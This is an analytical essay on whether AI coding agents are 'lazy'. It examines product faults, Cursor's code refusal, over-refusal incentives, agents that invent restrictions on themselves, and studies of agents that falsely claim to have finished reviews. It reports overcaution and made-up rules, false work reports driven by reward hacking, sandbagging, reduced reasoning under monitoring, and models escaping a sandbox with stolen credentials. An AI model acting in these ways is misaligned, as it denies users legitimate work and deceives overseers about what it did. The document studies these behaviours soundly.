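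An effort setting and a line in the system prompt are both product constraints. Anthropic trains its models to respond to them, as DeepSeek does with its effort levels, but someone at the company chooses the default. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were justified and that the models were not to blame.

### The decline that began in February

Willison's conclusion holds for the faults that Anthropic confirmed, but those faults explain only part of what Vanik recorded in his logs, which end on 1 April.

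| Change | In force | Reported effect | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 | From 9 February | No reasoning on some turns, with invented details | All but the first ten days |
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Last four weeks |
| Earlier reasoning discarded every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | Last week |
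| 25-word limit between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Slightly worse code | None |

The script's log covers 8 to 25 March, so medium effort is the only confirmed fault that could have led to the phrases it caught. The bug that discarded reasoning could have contributed to what the audit found in its last days. From 24 March, Vanik interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, about twice as often as before, and Claude visibly changed its mind more often. The 25-word limit came two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, so it can't explain anything in it.

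Most of the fall in reading happened before any of these faults. The weekly number of reads per edit, starting 26 January, was 21.8, 6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. It had already fallen to about 3 in the second half of February, when the default effort was still high. The estimated length of the reasoning had also fallen by two-thirds, and it didn't fall further after 4 March. Vanik may have set the effort level himself, in which case the new default wouldn't have affected him.

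Adaptive thinking fits these dates better, and Cherny accepted that it would have affected the length of the reasoning. But it arrived on the same day as Opus 4.6, and the audit doesn't separate the old model from the new one. In a note at the end, Claude describes "my own Read:Edit ratio dropping from 6.6 to 2.0", although the sessions before 9 February must have used an earlier model. The ratio might have dropped because Opus 4.6 reads less before editing, regardless of its reasoning budget.

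The work changed as well. The steepest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before both the new model and adaptive thinking, in weeks that the audit counts as good. The logs start on 30 January, so the first of those weeks contains only three days, and an agent new to a project has more to read. In early March, Vanik went from running one to three agents at a time to running ten or more. With his attention divided among so many agents, he would probably have seen more mistakes even if the model had not changed.

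Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the bug may have caused the turns without reasoning, since a model whose reasoning is discarded looks from outside much like one that produced none. That might explain the five conversations Cherny read in early April, though he reported that the model had produced no reasoning, which is a different fault. The bug can't explain the decline in Vanik's logs that began in mid-February, because it didn't exist yet. Adaptive thinking is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of that decline.

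### A laziness guard and an effort setting

"Lazy" served Vanik well as a description. It drew his attention to habits he could list, search for and count, and several of them did become more common together. It also led him to a workable patch, a script that at least once per turn overrides the model's decision to stop, whether the model is unwilling, short of reasoning or merely imitating the way programmers sign off at the end of a day. The audit doesn't report how good the work was after each forced continuation, so the patch may have increased the amount of work without improving its quality.

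The corrections sound like a manager's reprimands. One reads, "You are a machine. Continue working." Most also contain an instruction or a fact, such as that sessions have no limit, which could help even a model with no desire to avoid work. Vanik could find out which part matters by removing the reprimands and keeping the instructions and facts.

His audit doesn't blame Claude's character either. It uses "lazy" for the behaviour and explains it by a shortage of reasoning, which it attributes to Anthropic. It matched the decline to the weeks when Anthropic hid the reasoning, although by its own figures the decline had begun in February. But it was right to look for a cause in the product. Too little reasoning would also explain the changes of mind and the rewritten files, which laziness doesn't explain. The users who spoke of avoidance had gone further and inferred Claude's character from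 its behaviour. Someone who makes that inference will try to persuade the model to care more, and is less likely to look for an effort setting in a menu.

The quotations from Claude in the audit would have encouraged them. After one correction, Claude wrote, "That was lazy and wrong. I was trying to dodge a code generator issue". But models readily agree with criticism, and in its closing note Claude wrote that it couldn't tell from the inside whether it was thinking deeply. If so, it could not have known that it had been dodging the issue.

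"Lazy" is a more plausible description of a model using adaptive thinking than of the confirmed faults, because the model's own output determines how much it reasons, rather than a budget somebody else has fixed. A model that gets a question wrong without thinking, when it could have answered correctly, resembles a person who can't be bothered, but it also resembles a person who thinks the question is easy. Researchers could tell these apart by giving the model the same questions with and without a warning that earlier attempts had gone wrong. A model that had misjudged the difficulty should reason more after the warning, and one that was avoiding effort should do so less reliably.

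Vanik could also have used the script to measure how much of the behaviour came from the effort setting, by running it for two weeks at medium effort and two weeks at high effort, on similar work with the same model. The difference in the counts would have shown how many of the 173 interruptions changing the setting in the menu could have prevented. The published log stops on 25 March, before Anthropic restored the old default.

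## Work declined under a rule

Users also call a model lazy when it openly declines a task. In March 2025, a programmer was using a free trial of the code editor Cursor to build a racing game. After about 750 to 800 lines, the assistant stopped producing code. According to *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025), it wrote, "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work." It advised the programmer to develop the logic alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool tells user to learn coding* quotes a further warning about "dependency and reduced learning opportunities".

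The programmer, janswist, reported this on Cursor's forum as a possible 800-line limit (*Cursor told me I should learn coding*, 2025). Repeatedly asking the model to continue had produced much the same reply. The lecture was also misplaced, since janswist was a senior developer who had chosen to make a game because the work was unfamiliar. Another forum user recommended telling the model that all the developers had been fired because of it.

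Tom's Hardware suspected that a limit of the trial version caused the refusal. TechSpot repeated a guess that the model had learned this behavior from forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers often discourage people from asking for too much help. One Cursor user had three files of more than 1,500 lines and had never seen such a refusal, which counts against a general limit on length.

A later reply in janswist's thread, apparently from someone at Cursor, offered a simpler explanation. The screenshot suggested that janswist had pressed "Quick Question" instead of the submit button. When a user does this, Cursor tells the model that it cannot write code and can only answer in text. So janswist was asking the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to keep generating code while Cursor was telling it not to. janswist agreed, and had not known that another part of Cursor was meant for writing code.

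This explanation rests on a screenshot, and nobody in the thread reports trying the same request with both buttons. Still, it accounts for the refusal and the other user's long files. The guess about Stack Overflow could also be right, because an instruction not to write code explains why the model declined but not why it brought up learning. Anyone who took the reply for laziness would have kept nagging the model, when using a different button would probably have worked.

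### Blaming safety training in 2023

Rohit Krishnan thought rules were the problem when GPT-4 gave him only three lines of a table in November 2023. In a post quoted by Digital Trends, he wrote that OpenAI had "safety-ed" the model until it was "lazy and incompetent". He also complained that GPT-4 had called a file too long to convert, failed to read a link and claimed that it was not allowed to read a Python file.

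Only the last of these sounds like a refusal rule, and it may have been a restriction on the files that ChatGPT's tools could open. The problem with the link suggests a missing or broken tool. A rule against harmful content is unlikely to permit three rows of the table and forbid the fourth. Safety training might still have contributed indirectly, by making phrases such as "I can't" more likely in general. But Krishnan seems to have happened upon four different faults in the same week, and calling them all "lazy" made them look like a single fault.

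### How a rule leads to a refusal

Developers can teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example requests paired with refusals. The model learns which features of a request tend to precede a refusal. In reinforcement learning, graders give low marks to answers that break a rule, so training makes such answers rarer. Many developers write their rules down. When OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, the company planned to use the document as guidelines for the people who do this training (OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*). A system prompt can add a rule without any training, as Cursor's did.

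None of these methods guarantees that the model learns the purpose of a rule. If the training examples include many refusals to explain how to kill someone, the model may also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a child process, a routine way to stop part of a running program, because the wording is similar. Applying a rule to harmless requests it wasn't meant for is called over-refusal.

Grading can also encourage unnecessary refusals. Suppose that in training a model loses 10 points for answering a forbidden request, 1 point for refusing a harmless one, and none for a correct decision. If the chance that a request is forbidden is *p*, the expected penalty is 10*p* for answering and 1 − *p* for refusing. Refusing therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, however long the job is. A model trained to minimise this penalty would refuse every request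 with a 10% chance of being forbidden, and nine out of ten of those refusals would be unnecessary.

OpenAI has tried to make its models' refusals less blunt. In September 2025, it changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to "safe completion", in which a model helps as far as it safely can instead of declining (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was partly meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends". Safe completion should be more useful than a flat refusal, but it also produces more partial answers, which look like unfinished work unless the model states what it has left out.

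### What OpenAI wants a model to do instead

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that if an instruction cannot be fulfilled, "the assistant should be explicit about this". The model should then attempt the remaining instructions, and refuse altogether only if there is no way to proceed. If a rule barred the model from translating three of the 40 dictionary entries, it should translate the other 37 and point out that three are missing. Translating 12 and adding "and so on" would not meet this standard, whatever the cause.

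In the first version of the Spec, OpenAI asked models to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The Spec also ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Claude isn't an OpenAI model, but by this ranking it would have been right not to write code for janswist, since the instruction came from Cursor, the developer. The lecture would still have been a fault. "I can't write code in this mode" would have been accurate and would have led the programmer to use the other button.

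OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a user can't determine from the Spec why a model did less than asked in a particular case. But when an OpenAI model quietly does less than the user asked, it isn't following the company's published policy on refusals.

### Agents that go ahead when they should stop

If models were lazy, they should be quick to stop when a task gives them a good reason. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would stop in such cases, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other differed in a single detail that made it wrong to go ahead, such as missing information, a broken tool or contradictory records. In one faulty task, the user wanted a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, but the official registry listed the 2025 version.

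To pass a pair, an agent had to do the sound task and either openly decline the faulty one or ask for clarification about it. Stopping without explanation didn't count. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the task and acts with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 passed fewer than half. Models that were better at ordinary tasks were not reliably better at holding back on faulty ones.

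Some agents declined a task after carrying out part of it. A user might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent would cancel the flight, find no suitable replacement and report that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight.

The score doesn't measure overeagerness alone, because an agent also fails a pair if it gets the sound task wrong. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model. Still, a worker who wanted to avoid effort would welcome a contradiction in the records as a reason to stop, if she noticed it. The agents that went ahead either missed the reason to stop or noticed it too late, and neither fault looks like laziness. Users may well call an agent lazy when it correctly stops, since someone who expected a briefing would receive only a question about dates.

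### Restrictions that nobody imposed

Other agents hold back when nothing prevents them from continuing. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated households and workplaces for 60 days each. Each simulation contained 24 problems for the assistant to notice and resolve, such as an insurance premium that the insurer listed as unpaid although the bank had a receipt. Over three runs, the systems made 3,456 attempts, of which 2,096 failed.

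The researchers set aside 160 failures that were due only to normal limits, such as quotas, and identified the main problem in each of the others where the evidence allowed. In 18.9% of these 1,936 failures, the agent imposed a restriction on itself that the task didn't contain. After one agent's request was rejected, it wrote a note that it must wait for another record. The rejection had set no such condition, but the agent reread the note on later days and kept waiting.

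Qwen had the highest share of such failures (29.8%), which in a person would look like making excuses, but it was also one of the busier systems. It made 12,553 tool calls, compared with 8,049 for Anthropic's Fable, and resolved almost the same number of problems (206, compared with Fable's 208). Reporting risks and setting up conditions to monitor accounted for about 44% of the difference in calls. Qwen's behavior looked more like overcaution than idleness. OpenAI's Astra had the lowest share, 2.4%, though it ran in different software from the other five systems.

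In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly forbade them to contact someone. After a correction, the agents made the inquiries they were allowed to make and still obeyed real bans. The correction was enough, without any appeal to motivation. But because the researchers planted the false ban, the result doesn't show that a correction works equally well on a restriction that an agent has invented and saved in its own notes.

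### Changing the content and then the length

Most refusal rules depend on a request's topic, while a length prior depends on how much text the request calls for. A user can therefore tell them apart by changing the topic and keeping the length the same, or the reverse. The table shows what to expect if a rule covers the dictionary of fishing terms, if the model tends to write short lists, or if the software caps its output.

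| Request | Refusal rule | Length prior | Output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 entries from the dictionary | Declines | Stops after about 12 | Breaks off, perhaps in mid-entry |
| 40 similar entries the user wrote herself | Completes them | Stops after about 12 | Breaks off, perhaps in mid-entry |
| Two entries from the dictionary | Declines | Completes them | Completes them |

The request with the user's own entries is the most informative, because some rules depend on both content and length. A rule against reproducing long extracts from copyrighted books might block 40 dictionary entries and allow two, just as a length prior would, but it shouldn't affect 40 entries the user wrote herself. o3-mini's refusals to write 8,192 words are a harder case, since they seem to have depended on length alone.

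To check whether a rule in the system prompt caused a refusal, a user can instead send the same request through a different part of the product. janswist could have asked for ten lines of code with the Quick Question button and then for the original code with the submit button. If the explanation on the forum is right, the model would have declined the small job and done the large one, the opposite of what one would expect from a lazy programmer.

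Another user in the same thread had made a similar comparison by accident. Gemini refused to write code when this user asked in Turkish, but began at once when given the same prompt in English. The subject and the amount of work were the same, so laziness would not explain the difference. Perhaps Gemini's training on what to refuse had carried over badly to Turkish, though one user's recollection is weak evidence for that.

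Comparisons like these are only fair if the product stays the same throughout. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the reasoning time of GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting and didn't restore it until 4 February. A user who tried one version of a request before the change and another after it could easily have blamed the wording for a difference in the results. It is fairer to send all the versions on the same day, several times each.

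Training can also link the length of a model's answers to their content. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of its responses, then withdrew it within a week because automatic monitoring had found more content flags. The company didn't explain the connection. If the change in length led to the extra flags, a change to the rules on content might also affect how long answers are.

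### Refusals and excuses

This testing is a lot to ask of someone who wanted a list translated. She can't see the rules, so "I can't reproduce this dictionary" and "remaining entries omitted for brevity" both look to her like excuses for not finishing the work. OpenAI accepts that users may not know about developers' instructions, and its Spec allows models to withhold confidential information. A model can therefore follow a rule correctly and still give a vague reason for declining, or none.

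The objection is right that a stated reason is poor evidence of the cause, but that doesn't show that the cause is laziness. If a colleague claims that the printer is broken but it works, we suspect that he didn't want to do the printing, because people usually invent reasons to cover a motive. A model can give a false reason without such a motive, because refusals usually come with a reason. The reply to janswist gave a false reason, concern for the programmer's education, but the likely cause was an instruction from Cursor.

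An open refusal at least lets the user know that the work is missing, even if the explanation is wrong. She can then rephrase the request, try another model or do the job herself. She wouldn't think to do any of these if an agent falsely reported that it had finished.

### What would count as reluctance

A pharmacist who won't hand over antibiotics without a prescription may be willing to fetch them from the shelf. She would refuse just as firmly if the box were already on the counter, so her refusal is no evidence of how she feels about the work. Similarly, if a rule is enough to explain why a model declined a task, the refusal is no reason to suppose that the model was also reluctant to do the work.

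When a persuasive message gets a model to do what it has just refused, the message often contains information that bears on the rule, so the change isn't clear evidence that the model was reluctant. If the user explains that she compiled the dictionary herself, copyright is no longer an obstacle, just as the pharmacist would change her answer on seeing a prescription. An appeal that adds no relevant information, such as a promise of money, would be a better test of reluctance.

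Researchers could get better evidence by varying the amount of work while keeping the sensitivity of the content constant. They could take harmless requests that are close to what a rule prohibits and write versions with one, 20 and 200 items. If the model refused longer lists more often and cited the same rule each time, the rule might be a pretext. But the rule might also depend on length, or the model might tend to decline any long task.

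To separate these explanations, the researchers could give the model a program that processes all 200 items in one call. The request would be just as large and the material just as sensitive, but the model would have almost nothing to write. If refusals then fell to the level for one item, the amount of work would be the most likely reason for the earlier refusals. The OptionWorld records might allow a rougher check without a new experiment. If agents invent restrictions to avoid effort, they should do so more often when a problem still needs many steps than when one message would resolve it.

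## Agents that report work they did not do

In July 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who had given Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The account is second-hand, since Fortune heard it from Russell rather than from the user, but researchers have since found the same fault in controlled tests.

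OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published with its coding agent Codex, described similar behavior a year earlier. In early tests, Codex often claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. Laziness is an odd explanation for this, since Codex could have stopped and reported that the code was missing.

### Counting the unopened files

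In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs similar to the one in Russell's story. Each job was to review a collection of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing program or to vet mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the models' context windows, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the logs to see which files' contents had reached the agent. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file.

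Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user in its final report, either by claiming a complete review (409 runs) or by not mentioning the gap (213 runs). The table gives the results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a complete review |
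|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol skip files about equally often, so by that measure alone they are about equally lazy. But Opus 5 reported that it had skipped files in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6-sol did so in only 3 of 59.

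A run counted as incomplete if the agent left even one file unread, so an agent that claimed to have read all 80 files would count as overclaiming whether it had read 79 or 11. Still, the unread files often mattered. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file.

False reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 435 reports that agents wrote for programmers in real sessions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported.

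### When a report earns more than the work

A likely cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what it was meant to measure. If the grader in reinforcement learning checks only the final report, it can't distinguish an agent that opened 11 files from one that opened 80. Models learn phrases such as "all tests pass" from human writing, so some attempts will include a confident report but little work. When these attempts score well, training makes such reports more likely.

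Suppose a model gets 1 point if the grader accepts its result, minus a length penalty. If it does the work, the grader accepts the result 60% of the time and the penalty is 0.3, so it averages 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 points. If it reports the work as done without doing it, the grader accepts the report 40% of the time and the penalty is 0.05, so it averages 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 points. Training will therefore favour the false report, even though the grader rejects it more often. This can happen without the model calculating these averages or intending to deceive anyone.

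A model that learned to report work it did not do when checks were weak in training should do the same afterward wherever checks look as weak. Running a program can easily expose a false claim that it runs, but a report doesn't show whether the model read a file it claims to have read. If this explanation is right, a model should make more false claims about reading and reviewing than about code that a test suite will run. Smyth and colleagues tested only reviews, so their results can't confirm this prediction.

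There is better evidence that automatic graders are easy to fool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that language models acting as judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent has completed its task. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the simulation more accurate. But they also cite an experiment in which persuasive answers containing no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. A bare report probably has to be specific as well as confident to pass 40% of the time.

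### Paying for an honest admission

In the example, doing the work becomes the better choice once the grader accepts fewer than 35% of bare reports. Punishing false reports also helps. If every bare report the grader catches loses a further 0.1, the average for bare reports falls to 0.40 − 0.05 − (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for doing the work.

Impossible tasks also require a reward for admitting failure, because the work never succeeds and an honest admission would otherwise score nothing. Without the punishment, that reward would have to be more than 0.40 for an admission to score higher than the bare report, assuming that writing the admission also subtracts 0.05. But if the model could get that reward on any task, admitting failure would score higher than working, and the model would learn to give up. The grader therefore has to distinguish true admissions from false ones.

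OpenAI built training environments for Codex with deliberate obstacles, such as missing important files. It rewarded the model for correctly acknowledging these problems and penalised it for reporting results that didn't match its actions. On a set of artificial tasks with similar obstacles, the share in which the agent correctly stated that it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. The improvement came from changing what OpenAI rewarded, not from giving Codex more energy or a better attitude.

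Newer models have improved further on their makers' tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), at maximum reasoning effort GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. Digital Applied (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

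But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, and a model that has learned to describe its code honestly may still misreport how many files it has read.

### Bengio's "laziness" and the false report

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Nolan that reward hacking is "a sort of 'laziness'" in which models "take the path of least resistance". He said a model told not to fabricate research results may fabricate them anyway if that is easier, and then lie about it. He connected this with cost, since companies train models to solve problems without using too much computing.

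The worked example gives his view some support. If nothing were deducted for either option, doing the work would score 0.60 and the bare report 0.40, so the report scores higher only because of what is deducted for the work. In Russell's case, Claude also did much less than the user asked, and a user who thought of it as a shirker would have been right to check the files.

But avoiding effort can't explain Codex's claims to have completed impossible tasks, where falsely reporting success would be rewarded more than admitting failure even if the work took no effort. Reward hacking can also take a great deal of work, so it isn't always lazy. Nolan describes two OpenAI models that cheated on a cybersecurity test by breaking out of their isolated environment and using a previously unknown vulnerability and stolen credentials to get into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, where they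 had inferred the answers might be.

A more serious objection is that "lazy" draws attention to the 69 unopened files when the false report matters more. If Claude had written that it stopped after reviewing 11 files, the user could have asked it to review the rest. Because it claimed to have finished, the user might have shipped the code with 69 files unreviewed. A building inspector who visits 11 of 80 buildings and says so may be lazy, but if he signs certificates for all 80, the false certificates are a more serious fault than the missed visits.

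The two faults also need different remedies. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, additional agents working under the main one. The agents covered more files, but when they still missed some, a large majority of their reports were misleading. Similarly, an agent told to work harder might open 60 files and still claim to have opened 80.

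Comparing an agent's report with the log of its work is a direct way to catch false claims. OpenAI trained Codex to cite the files and terminal output behind its statements so that users could make this comparison. Yang and colleagues automated it with a program that checks each claim against the log. The program scored 93% on a measure that balances missed false reports against false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored without the program, when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Catching a false claim early saves time. After a user challenged one, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

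### Four ways to arrive at "all 80 files are done"

A report like the one Russell described may result from reward hacking, but the agent may instead have lost track of its progress, made an honest error or been sandbagging.

| Explanation | Why the agent claims 80 files | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Reports of complete work scored well in training, whether or not they were true | Graders that check the log |
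| Lost track of progress | It no longer has an accurate picture of which files it has opened | A checklist that the harness updates |
| Honest error | It thinks a quick search or a subagent's word counts as a review | A clear definition of "reviewed" |
| Sandbagging | A poor review that looks complete serves some other goal | Removing the reason for that goal |

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents know how far they have got in a task. In one part of the study, agents handled customer service tasks, such as repairing a simulated customer's phone connection. They had to end each message to the customer with a label for the stage the task had reached: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point and inspecting the state of the simulated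 system. The labels don't measure how much work remains.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 used an acceptable label at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything and 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. They seem to have had little idea how far along they were mid-task, but most of the errors were in the wrong direction to explain Russell's case. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and only 10% to 18% claimed completion too soon. When the researchers ignored a formatting fault, GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it also named earlier stages.

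An agent that underestimates how much work it has done would be more likely to repeat work than to skip it. The labels may also have been confusing. An agent that has made one repair and is about to make another could reasonably call itself "ready to act", although the instructions reserved that label for agents that hadn't yet changed anything.

Losing track is also a poor explanation for the false claims in Smyth and colleagues' test, since the record of which files the agent had opened was in its context. Still, the model may not have used that record. One way to test this is to have the harness show the agent "11 of 80 files opened" just before it writes its report. If the agent then returns to the files or admits the gap, that supports the idea that it had lost track, but if it still claims 80, forgetting is not the whole explanation.

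Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents and users can mean different things by "completed". In scripted tasks with a step still to do, nine models claimed completion 6.2% of the time. When the researchers removed a tool needed for that step and assigned the step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%, though the task was still unfinished. The models may have been reporting that their own share was done. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more. An agent that hands 69 files to a subagent could make a similar mistake, especially if the subagent claims to have finished.

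Many false reports follow real work. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a programmer's database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors appeared when the programmer restarted the server. The new code was discarding every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had tried to fix the problem, but it reported the expected result as if it had observed it. Testing the repair would have exposed the fault, so a critic could still call the agent careless.

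Overconfidence also fits what Advani found on a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. Some agents had looked at the data but changed nothing. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after exploring very little. If agents were making false claims to avoid hard work, we would expect more false claims on the harder tasks.

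Honest error is a less convincing explanation when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the claim doesn't rest on an assumption about how code will behave. Reward hacking seems the best of the four explanations for such claims, at least when the agent missed many files. It would explain why the reports tend to overstate success and why changing the rewards made Codex more candid. But for Claude and most of the other models, researchers haven't traced which reports the training rewarded.

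Sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, is the hardest explanation to rule out from behaviour alone. OpenAI warns that a monitor that sees only a model's actions may be unable to tell it from a lack of ability. In Russell's case, though, nothing suggests that the agent had a goal that a bad review would have served. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, but it did find that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. That tendency to say what somebody wants to hear could produce a false report without any plan to do poor work.

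### Working less when nobody is watching

To show that an agent has a will to shirk, researchers would need evidence that it does less work when it expects nobody to check, as in the social loafing of Ringelmann's rope-pullers. Smyth and colleagues didn't vary what the agents believed about checking, so their results aren't evidence for or against such a will.

In a direct test, researchers would give agents the same 80 files under two conditions, telling them in one that a program will compare the report with the log and in the other that nobody will look at the log. Both prompts should make it equally clear that the agent must open every file, or the mention of a check could work as an extra instruction to be thorough. The researchers should count opened files and false claims separately. If the agents open equally few files in both conditions but admit it only when they expect a check,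 they are adjusting the report to the audience. If they open fewer files when they expect no check, they look more like shirkers.

Reward hacking could also produce the second result, since a model may have learned in training to recognise signs of weak checking and to work less when it finds them. Varying the length of the files would help separate the two explanations. An agent that is avoiding effort should skip many more files when each has 3,000 lines than when each has 30, and the difference should be greatest when it believes nobody will check. A learned response to the phrase "nobody will look" should depend less on file length. The researchers could also convey the lack of checking through a cue that training is unlikely to have included, such as a calendar entry showing that the reviewer is away until next month.

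Kane and colleagues built their small model, which skips list items when no one reviews its work, only to test a detection method. It shows that people can instil this pattern, not that the pattern arises by itself. They also studied a behaviour they had not instilled, in which the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger this, and only a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that did. A short test could likewise miss shirking that happens only in unusual circumstances.

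Models may also discount what they are told during a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. An agent that suspects a test might open all 80 files even after reading that nobody will look. Researchers could avoid this problem by varying the notice about checking during users' ordinary work, with their consent, and comparing the logs.

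When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes cut that reasoning disproportionately short. A lazy worker should do more when watched, but Astra wrote less. The comparison is limited, though, because the monitor was reading Astra's reasoning, not checking whether it had done the job.

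## Philosophical accounts of whether a model can be lazy

Even if an agent opened fewer files whenever it expected nobody to check, philosophers would disagree about whether it was lazy, because they disagree about what makes any description of a mind true.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real enough if attributing them picks out a pattern that lets us predict behaviour. He illustrates this with a set of printed frames, each made of 900 black or white dots. The frames show five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but when there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

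A user could apply Dennett's standard to a log of 1,000 requests, half of which the model finished. Recording each outcome separately takes 1,000 bits. If "it cuts tedious jobs short" correctly predicts 900 of the outcomes, listing the 100 exceptions takes about 470 bits, so the user has found a real pattern by that standard. But if "it stops lists after about a dozen items" correctly predicts 970, listing the 30 exceptions takes only about 195 bits.

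Dennett wouldn't conclude that the pattern of tedious jobs is an illusion. He imagines two people betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. The better choice depends on how much errors cost and how hard the predictions are to calculate. This is also why Dennett expects folk psychology to survive advances in neuroscience. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at her, but nobody could predict that from her neurons.

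That defence is weaker for "lazy", because the alternative descriptions are just as easy to use. One can predict that a model will end a list at about a dozen items without knowing anything about its weights. Dennett accepts that the design stance gives better predictions than the intentional stance but requires more calculation, and here it requires almost no extra calculation.

He also holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause, which experimenters can test by varying one thing at a time. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch". Its meaning to passers-by, rather than the colour of its lettering, predicts how many people it will attract. Gauthier found almost the reverse with GPT-4 Turbo's missing code. Offering the model $2,000 did not help, while a new file format tripled its score.

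### Tendencies and what lies behind them

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated many mental descriptions as statements about dispositions. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. On this view, to call someone lazy is to say that she tends to leave work undone when others would do it, and not necessarily to say anything about what she feels.

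A language model can easily meet this standard, since its weights give it definite tendencies, but so can a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps returning to its dock with half the floor still dirty. Smith and colleagues draw a helpful distinction between grades of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model that hits an output cap is like the stick insect, and one with a length prior is like the opossum. Only a model that stops because it judges the effort not worth making would be like the poker player. The user gets 12 entries in each case, so a dispositional account has to include what the model would do in other circumstances, such as if the work were shorter or someone were checking.

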